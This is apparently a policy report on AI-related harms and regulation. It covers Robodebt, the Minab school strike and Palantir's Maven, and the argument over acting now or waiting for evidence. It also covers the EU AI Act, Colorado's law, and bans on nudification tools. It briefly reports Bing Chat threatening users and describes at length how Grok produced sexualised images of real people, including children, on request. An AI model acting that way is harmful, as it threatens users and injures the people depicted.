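Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple automation, not AI. From 2015 to 2019 it compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax figure covered a whole year, so the program divided it by 26. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The program would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, and therefore as having hidden income while on benefits.

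Staff had previously used averaging more sparingly and asked employers for records. The scheme cut most of that work and required recipients to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for these debts. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against individual debts, but the department neither appealed the rulings nor stopped using averaging.

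The Australian government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Two mothers told a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The government conceded in court in 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. It later repaid or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million in a class-action settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission's 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel".

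A law that applied only to machine learning would not have covered Robodebt. The harm came from applying a bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people with little human review, which a government can do with software as simple as a spreadsheet.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had struck the school and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, also counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but had been fenced off from it since some time between 2013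 and 2016. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) reviewed show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink.

As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, although it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

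Whether the strike was careless is disputed. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime, which generally requires intent or recklessness. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Even if the military aimed at the building, the people who chose it may have believed it was still part of the base.

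Press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources, suggest why they might have believed this. People briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the school as a military target. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", even though the military's target-development platform displayed the alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account.

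The role of AI is less clear. Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helps military staff select targets and plan strikes. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, Maven included the school site in its recommendations for the first day, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg links partly to staff cuts.

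Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* emphasizes human failures instead. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison. The two accounts are compatible, because the false label would still have been in the records without Maven, but a slower process might have given someone time to notice the playground.

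Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure object recognition, but the reported mistake in Minab was an out-of-date record, so they are not conclusive evidence about that case.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). A person may well have approved the strike, but approval protects civilians only if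 that person has the time and information to reject a bad target. The public cannot judge whether that was the case until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

### The failures that recur

People trusted output that they had not verified. The lawyers could have checked it by looking up a case or rereading a transcript, which was little effort compared with the possible harm. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) argues that what a company is taken to know should depend on how quickly and reliably it could find out. On this view, a firm that avoids a quick check has made a deliberate choice, which may amount to wilful blindness or recklessness. The argument is persuasive for a citation but weaker for a military analyst with hundreds of targets, because checks that are quick individually may together take a long time. In that case, the careless party may be whoever set the pace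 or cut the staff.

Organisations also used systems in conditions where nobody had shown that they worked. Face recognition does much better on a clear, well-lit portrait than on a dim frame of security video. Robodebt's averaging was accurate for people with steady incomes, but people on welfare often have unsteady ones. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at a Michigan hospital. The system missed two thirds of those who developed the condition. Its developer had reported much better performance, which shows why a system needs to be tested on the people it will affect, even if it did well elsewhere.

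The people harmed often had no practical way to object. Robodebt allowed appeals in theory, but people had to find old payslips to disprove a debt without being able to see how the government had calculated it. A very sick patient may not have the strength to challenge an insurer. Organisations can also use appeals to detect a failing system, provided that somebody counts them and acts on the results. An appeal cannot undo a missile strike, so all the protection has to come beforehand.

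Several cases involved prior warnings. The face-match document carried a warning to Detroit's police not to treat it as grounds for arrest, and government lawyers had questioned Robodebt before it began. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts in Minab were on the targeting platform itself. Legally, ignoring a warning can turn negligence into recklessness, and the warning can also help show that later harm was foreseeable. Och (2026) notes in *Negligence & AI* that claimants can increasingly point to well-known problems such as hallucination and over-reliance to help show foreseeability. Courts may still disagree about who should pay, since some may treat a user's over-reliance as a separate cause that relieves the developer of liability.

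A rule written for malicious users would miss nearly all of these harms, because the lawyers were trying to win their cases and the detective was trying to catch a thief. A filter for criminal requests would not block "summarise this transcript", and every one of these users would have passed an identity check. A ban on using AI to deceive might apply to the New York lawyers once they had defended their fake cases, but the judge had already caught them by then. Criminal law could cover people who ignore warnings, if legislators make recklessness enough for an offence. To address unverified output, untested conditions and missing appeals, governments need to impose duties to check output, test systems in the conditions where they will be used, and give someone the power to reverse a decision.

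Lawyers already have a strong version of the duty to check. They sign what they file, their opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and a judge can punish them within weeks. This scrutiny helps explain why invented citations are among the best-documented AI errors, though many do little lasting damage. No one is paid to check the government's arithmetic on a welfare recipient's behalf, and a family living beside a military base does not know that its street is on a target list. Many AI laws exempt military uses, so a new duty to check might not apply to the deadliest of these cases.

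## Should governments act now or wait for better evidence?

Few people object to prosecuting a fraudster who clones a voice or fining a lawyer who cites invented cases. The argument over timing is about new rules, especially for general-purpose models, whose worst possible effects nobody has yet seen. A government that legislates now may guard against the wrong danger, but one that waits may not identify the real danger until people have been hurt.

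### The case for acting now

The case for acting now rests on four premises:

1. AI models improve faster than legislatures can write laws.
2. Some of the harm is permanent.
3. A technology becomes harder to control once people depend on it.
4. Much of the evidence about AI's risks will not exist until the law makes companies disclose it.

If these are all true, harm accumulates while a government waits for proof, and the proof may never arrive.

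Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. But fast progress also makes laws go out of date. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, so a model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it. The pace of progress is therefore a better argument for rules that officials can update than for passing any particular rule early.

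Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress does. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. If they are right, legislatures have more time than the pace of new model releases suggests. The argument is less reassuring about criminals, because a swindler can use a new voice-cloning tool on the day it comes out, without the staff retraining and regulatory approval that a hospital needs. Some large organisations are also moving quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is happening faster than the ability to protect against the risks is growing.

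Some harms are permanent. A bank can refund stolen money, but a girl cannot recall a faked nude once strangers have copied it, and a developer cannot recall a model's released weights. Permanence matters most when the harm is large and a rule would prevent it. It does not justify a rule by itself, since governments allow cars even though road deaths are permanent.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The premise about control comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known statement of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

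Schools illustrate how waiting for evidence can make regulation harder. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education, even if they turn out to harm learning. Suppose teachers rebuild their homework and exams around a chatbot, and researchers find five years later that pupils are learning less. A ban would then require new exams and retrained teachers, and the company selling the chatbot would have the money and motive to fight it. A ban before any school adopted the chatbot would have cost almost nothing, but nobody could have justified it without evidence of harm.

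General-purpose models may make the problem worse, because a few of them underpin products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Withdrawing a faulty model could disrupt all the organisations that rely on it.

According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct and policies that keep several technical options open. This differs from early regulation, which people often cite him to support. A hospital that can switch between two suppliers' models, for instance, can drop one if it proves unsafe. The same advice applies to laws, because a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology when officials build careers on administering it and consultants earn fees from explaining it.

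### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. Part of the difficulty is that developers know things outsiders do not, such as which safety problems arose during training and how a model did in internal tests. The leading companies also have more capable systems than those they sell, so independent researchers often study models that their makers have already surpassed.

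Many people have asked governments to wait for better evidence, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on powerful models in 2024, saying that AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kinds of rule until researchers understood AI's marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. These requests are reasonable, because the fraud figures show how easily people can mistake harm that involves AI for harm that AI adds.

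But Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because a victim's lawyer might read the document in court. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies have reported few of their known AI incidents to investors, so a government that relies on companies to volunteer proof could wait indefinitely.

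Casper and colleagues address this question by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require the label, because the label supplies information. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures for AI, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States had fully put in place only one of the fifteen, a government AI institute. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the EU and the United States had all begun to introduce measures that generate evidence.

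Casper and colleagues dismiss the risk of unnecessary paperwork too quickly when they call it "practically negligible". A report that takes a large developer an afternoon may take a small one several weeks, and an agency that receives thousands of badly designed forms may learn nothing from them. They respond more convincingly to the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. If it does, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

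Some critics compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a doctor testified to the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can exploit doubt, but the evidence on AI-assisted biological weapons is thin, and people with no financial interest in AI can say so too.

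Governments can also gather some evidence without regulating AI developers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be informed guesses, but other experts could examine the assumptions behind them.

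### A worked example

Whether a government should act now or wait depends heavily on how easily it can correct a mistake. Suppose a rule makes society worse off by 10 units a year, and there is a 20% chance that the technology it covers is dangerous. A dangerous technology does 100 units of harm each year without the rule and none with it. After one year, everybody learns whether the technology is dangerous.

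| What happens after the first year | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| The government drops the rule if it is needless | 10 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| A needless rule lasts ten years in all | 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| A needless rule lasts ten years, but half the yearly harm from a late start also continues for nine more years | 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 | 0.2 × (100 + 9 × 50) = 110 |

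The table leaves out the cost of the rule from the second year onwards if the technology is dangerous, because the government would then need the rule whether or not it had waited. When a needless rule is easy to drop, acting costs half as much as waiting. When it would last ten years, acting carries an 80% chance of paying 90 for nothing, and waiting is much cheaper. Acting and waiting cost the same when a needless rule would last about two and a quarter years. If the harm is also hard to reverse, acting becomes cheaper again.

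The assumptions that the rule works perfectly and that the chance of danger is as high as 20% both favour acting. If the rule prevented only half the harm, the expected loss from acting would be 20 even if the rule were easy to drop, and the government would have no reason to prefer acting. Waiting has the lower expected loss in all three cases if the chance of danger is below 10%, and in the case of lasting harm if it is below about 16%.

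A third assumption, that the truth will come out by itself, also favours waiting but may not hold in practice. Suppose the harm stays hidden unless the rule makes companies report accidents. Over ten years, waiting then has an expected cost of 200. Acting has an expected cost of 28, made up of 10 for the first year and 18 for the 20% chance of needing the rule for nine more. This calculation underlies Casper and colleagues' argument for disclosure.

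### How fast should an economy adopt a risky technology?

MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman built a fuller model of a similar problem. In it, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

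In one illustrative model, there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would take twenty years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times what a sector produces. The 20% chance falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, and to about 8% after twenty. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, then speed up as confidence grows. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6% and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8%.

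A better technology should spread more slowly because it can do more harm when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it. But when the possible damage is small compared with the output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

These results again depend on reversibility. In the model, a sector should switch when the gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, and that loss is multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If every sector could switch back immediately, the expected loss would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

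In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The two economists note that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social network. One of their remedies is a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors can adopt the technology when they choose and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date.

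The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk, and they stress that the true values are hugely uncertain. Their model also leaves out the harm from a bad rule that nobody can repeal, which determined the result in the second case in the table. And they assume that society learns about the danger just by waiting, however few people use the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also allow for learning from use. They recommend an adjustable cap on how fast a technology can scale up, and prove that it gives the best guarantee in the worst case. Such a cap lets a regulator learn from a thousand users before there are a million. The regulator would still have to decide what to count, since a thousand schoolchildren and a thousand virologists pose very different risks.

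### Objections to acting early

A rule aimed at an imaginary danger can waste money and leave the people who write compliance reports with less time for a real one. It may also lead voters to believe that the government has dealt with the problem. This is a strong objection to detailed rules against dangers that nobody understands, but it has little force against a rule on unchecked facial recognition matches or faked nudes, because police and victims already know what the harm looks like.

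Large companies may also shape early rules to suit themselves. If compliance costs £1 million a year, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up with ten employees may close. Officials understand a technology least when it is new, so they rely on experts employed by the biggest companies and may end up requiring whatever those companies already do. Exempting small firms helps, though it would also exempt the makers of many nudify apps. Delay can also serve large companies, and companies lobby for inaction as well as for rules. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen co-authors who asked for strong evidence had industry ties that their article did not list, though these ties do not make the argument wrong.

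Regulation can also deprive people of AI's benefits. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Suppose such cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. Two more years of tests would mean 2,000 deaths that the cars could have prevented, although nobody could identify which victims would have lived. A government should count these losses when it assesses a rule. They can be very large for a ban or a licence, and are usually small for a duty to report accidents. Good rules can also speed up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if regulation can prevent misuse, adopting the technology faster may become the best policy.

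The worked example gives most weight to the concern that rules will outlast the reasons for them. An expiry date is one way to address this. If the rule in the example ended automatically after two years, acting would cost slightly less than waiting (18 versus 20), even if the legislature never repealed the rule. But companies may do the minimum and hope that the rule lapses, and a distracted legislature may let a useful one expire.

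Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controlling the models can be enough. A bank that holds unusual transfers for a day can stop a thief whichever model he used to clone a voice, and a hospital that can work on paper for a week can survive many kinds of cyberattack. These measures remain useful even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as protect them, for example by finding ways to test new drugs faster.

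The argument for resilience changes what a government should do first, but it doesn't support waiting, because resilience also needs government action. A bank might not delay customers' payments unless the law requires every bank to do so, and a public hospital needs money for backup systems. For some harms, resilience is also a poor substitute for prevention. A country can stockpile vaccines and masks against an engineered virus, but many people might die before the supplies reached everyone.

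### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT launched. As Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, the proposal regulated a system according to whether its intended use was "high risk", as in hiring or law enforcement. That works for a program that ranks job applicants but works poorly for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use, so legislators had to add separate rules for these models before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

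The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days before the deadline and postponed them. Rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the amendment aims to reduce the regulatory burden and address acknowledged implementation problems. The amendment left the provisions for general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm Heuking (2026), and added to the list of banned practices.

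Critics of early regulation can fairly say that the 2021 proposal missed the technology that soon mattered most, but legislators corrected this before the law passed. Europe has also postponed the high-risk rules before they applied to anyone, so it still has no evidence of whether they work. Because of the delay, companies that prepared on time spent money sooner than they needed to, and a person whom a program wrongly rejects for a job in early 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable.

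### Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law covered "high-risk" systems and required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by software on grounds such as race or sex. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), critics objected to the law's breadth, its cost to businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. The state postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court in April, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

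Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the bill, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

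Dropping a broad duty because its costs and benefits were uncertain is consistent with Casper and colleagues' advice. But Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado also dropped the requirement for impact assessments, in which a company examines whom its system might harm. Opponents of laws like Colorado's had argued that there was little evidence of AI discrimination, and the assessments might have provided some. Goodwin attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, which was also evident in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in Europe's decision to delay its own. The Colorado law had never been in force, so none of this was evidence of how it worked.

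Colorado's new law on automated decision-making technology is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's draft rules still had that date when officials held a hearing on them on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. It also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, which could still delay the law's start.

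Both histories weaken the claim that early AI rules are hard to remove. They suggest instead that a broad law can attract so much opposition that legislators weaken or postpone it before anyone finds out whether it works. A narrower law might have survived long enough to produce results.

### Harms that spread in the meantime

Harm from AI misuse can grow while governments wait for better evidence. AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse multiplied between 2024 and 2025, and few legislatures can finish a major bill in that time. Such material was already illegal in many countries, so the lack of a law was only part of the problem. Apps that create fake nude images from photographs of adults are a clearer case for acting early. The victims were easy to identify, the apps had little legitimate use, and a legislature that banned them too broadly could have amended the ban later.

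In other cases governments had the evidence and did not act on it. Australia went ahead with Robodebt despite its own lawyers' warnings. Detroit did not restrict arrests based on face matches until 2024, four years after the arrest of Robert Williams and a year after that of Porcha Woodruff. A rule requiring some independent evidence would have added a few hours of detective work per case, and the city could have repealed it at any time.

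## Which harmful uses can the law ban by name?

The narrowest guardrail is a ban on an output, tool or practice that the law describes, such as an app for making fake nudes. A court applying such a ban compares what the defendant did with that description. It does not need to know how capable a model is or, in the simplest cases, whether its developer took enough care.

Banning a use by name works best when the harm is visible in the output. A realistic video of a child being abused is harmful whoever made it, and a statute can list the few people with a good reason to handle one, such as police officers. For a realistic nude image of an adult, the court also needs to know whether the person shown consented, and that person can usually say. For a cloned voice, the court has to look beyond the clip for evidence of deceit.

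Even when a ban is narrow, the legislature has to choose whom to punish. For a fake nude, that could be the person who makes it, the person who publishes it, the company that supplies the app or the website that leaves the image up. The United States, Britain and the European Union have made different choices.

### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the main US federal law, makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" certain intimate images online. It covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made images that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of someone identifiable. If the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must show that she did not consent to publication and had not exposed herself that way in public or commercially, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused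 harm or was intended to.

A man who posts a fake of his ex-girlfriend as a joke can therefore commit the offence if she suffers psychologically or loses her job, even if he meant her no harm. He faces up to two years in prison. If the person shown is under 18, the maximum is three years, but the prosecutor must prove that he meant to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a fake is a separate crime, which helps victims of blackmail.

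The Act does not make it a crime to create a fake or to supply the app that makes it, so a student who makes a fake nude of an adult classmate and keeps it on his phone has not broken this law.

Since 19 May 2026, the second half of the Act has required websites and apps that mainly host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must include a signature, enough information to locate the image, contact details and a brief statement that the person shown did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, and a platform that ignores it faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

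### The British offences

English law applies even if nobody shares the image. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult without her consent, unless he reasonably believes that she consents. The image must look like a photograph or film of her in an intimate state. Asking someone else to make the image is also a crime, even if nobody makes it or the person asked lives abroad. Each offence carries up to six months in prison, and a "reasonable excuse" is a defence.

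The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends criminal liability to toolmakers. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make, adapt or supply "a thing" for use in generating such images, and a thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, described the clause as a ban on nudification tools. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for this use, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the supplier intended. A supplier can escape conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent images being made without consent. The maximum sentence is three years, and directors who consented to the offence or knowingly ignored it can go to prison too.

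Parliament wrote a stricter rule for tools that make child sexual abuse images. Possessing one will be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Suppliers will not be able to argue in their defence that they took reasonable steps, but anyone who did not know what the tool was, and had no reason to suspect, will have a defence. The offence was not yet in force as of July 2026. It applies only to tools "made or adapted" for creating such images, so an ordinary image generator is not covered merely because an abuser might misuse it.

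The same statute introduces a duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

### The European Union's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a list of practices outright. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices under EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the original bans took effect in February 2025 and cover systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or perform social scoring. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character in a way that leads to unjustified treatment. The list also includes building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs online, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions. Police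 may use live face recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances.

Some of these practices are much easier to recognise than others. An inspector can find out whether a company collected images of faces indiscriminately. Banned manipulation is harder to prove because officials must show that a system distorted someone's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm, and both points are open to dispute.

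The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include the ban on nudification, but the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both added it to their positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented.

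A company breaks the rule if it markets a system whose "intended purpose" is to generate such material. It can also break the rule with a general-purpose chatbot if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the chatbot lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

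For general-purpose systems, then, the ban is partly a duty of care. People can agree on which images are forbidden and still disagree about how good a filter has to be. The Commission's draft guidelines on this question are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The AI Act also prohibits deployers from using a system to make this material. But private individuals are not deployers under the Act, so a boy who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude is a matter for his country's criminal law.

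| Conduct involving a fake nude of an adult | US Take It Down Act | England and Wales | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it at home | Not covered | Crime since 6 February 2026 | Not covered |
| Publishing it | Crime since May 2025 | Already a crime | Left to national criminal law |
| Supplying a tool for making it | Not covered | Crime since 29 June 2026 | Banned since 2 December 2026 |
| Leaving it online after a complaint | Civil penalty since 19 May 2026 | 48-hour duty, enacted in April 2026 | Left to other EU law |

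### Grok in January 2026

xAI built its chatbot, Grok, into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026 a user could reply to someone's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in public. The person in the photograph did not have to agree or even know. Some users had Grok undress children or put them in sexual positions, and some of the pictures showed children coming to physical harm, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Earlier nudify apps had produced a file that someone then had to share, whereas Grok made and published the image in one step, often in front of the victim's own followers.

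The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It sampled 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum, but the figure is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted people in swimwear as sexualised and did not establish who had consented. Its 3 million figure therefore measures what people used the feature for, and the number of illegal images was smaller.

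On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could abuse the feature but did not make it safer. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. All three countries had lifted their blocks by 1 February, after X promised or introduced further safeguards.

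Blocking got results within weeks because a government can order local internet companies to cut off a service without first proving a case against its owner. The blocks also cut off everyone who used Grok for something harmless. Despite the promised safeguards, an investigation in June still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on xAI's Grok platform, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

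Regulators in Europe took the slower route. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X said publicly that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. In mid-October Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation.

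The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that the reports should have included it. She also points to internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. As of 3 December, the investigation had not produced an outcome. French prosecutors suspected in March that Elon Musk, who controls X, had encouraged the controversy to raise the company's value.

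Much of the law in the table did not yet apply in January. In the US, publishing a fake was already a crime, but the 48-hour deadline for platforms did not apply until May. Britain had passed an offence of creating a fake in 2025 but had not yet brought it into force. It did so on 6 February because of the Grok controversy, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) notes. The EU had no ban on nudification.

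Some of the images Grok generated would still be lawful under the new rules. The EU's ban on fakes of adults excludes partial nudity that does not reveal intimate parts, and the American definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so neither covers an ordinary picture of a woman in a bikini. The English definition is wider and includes body parts visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. Legislators have to set a clear limit if they want courts to apply a definition easily, and chatbot users soon learn which images fall outside it.

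### What the bans have changed so far

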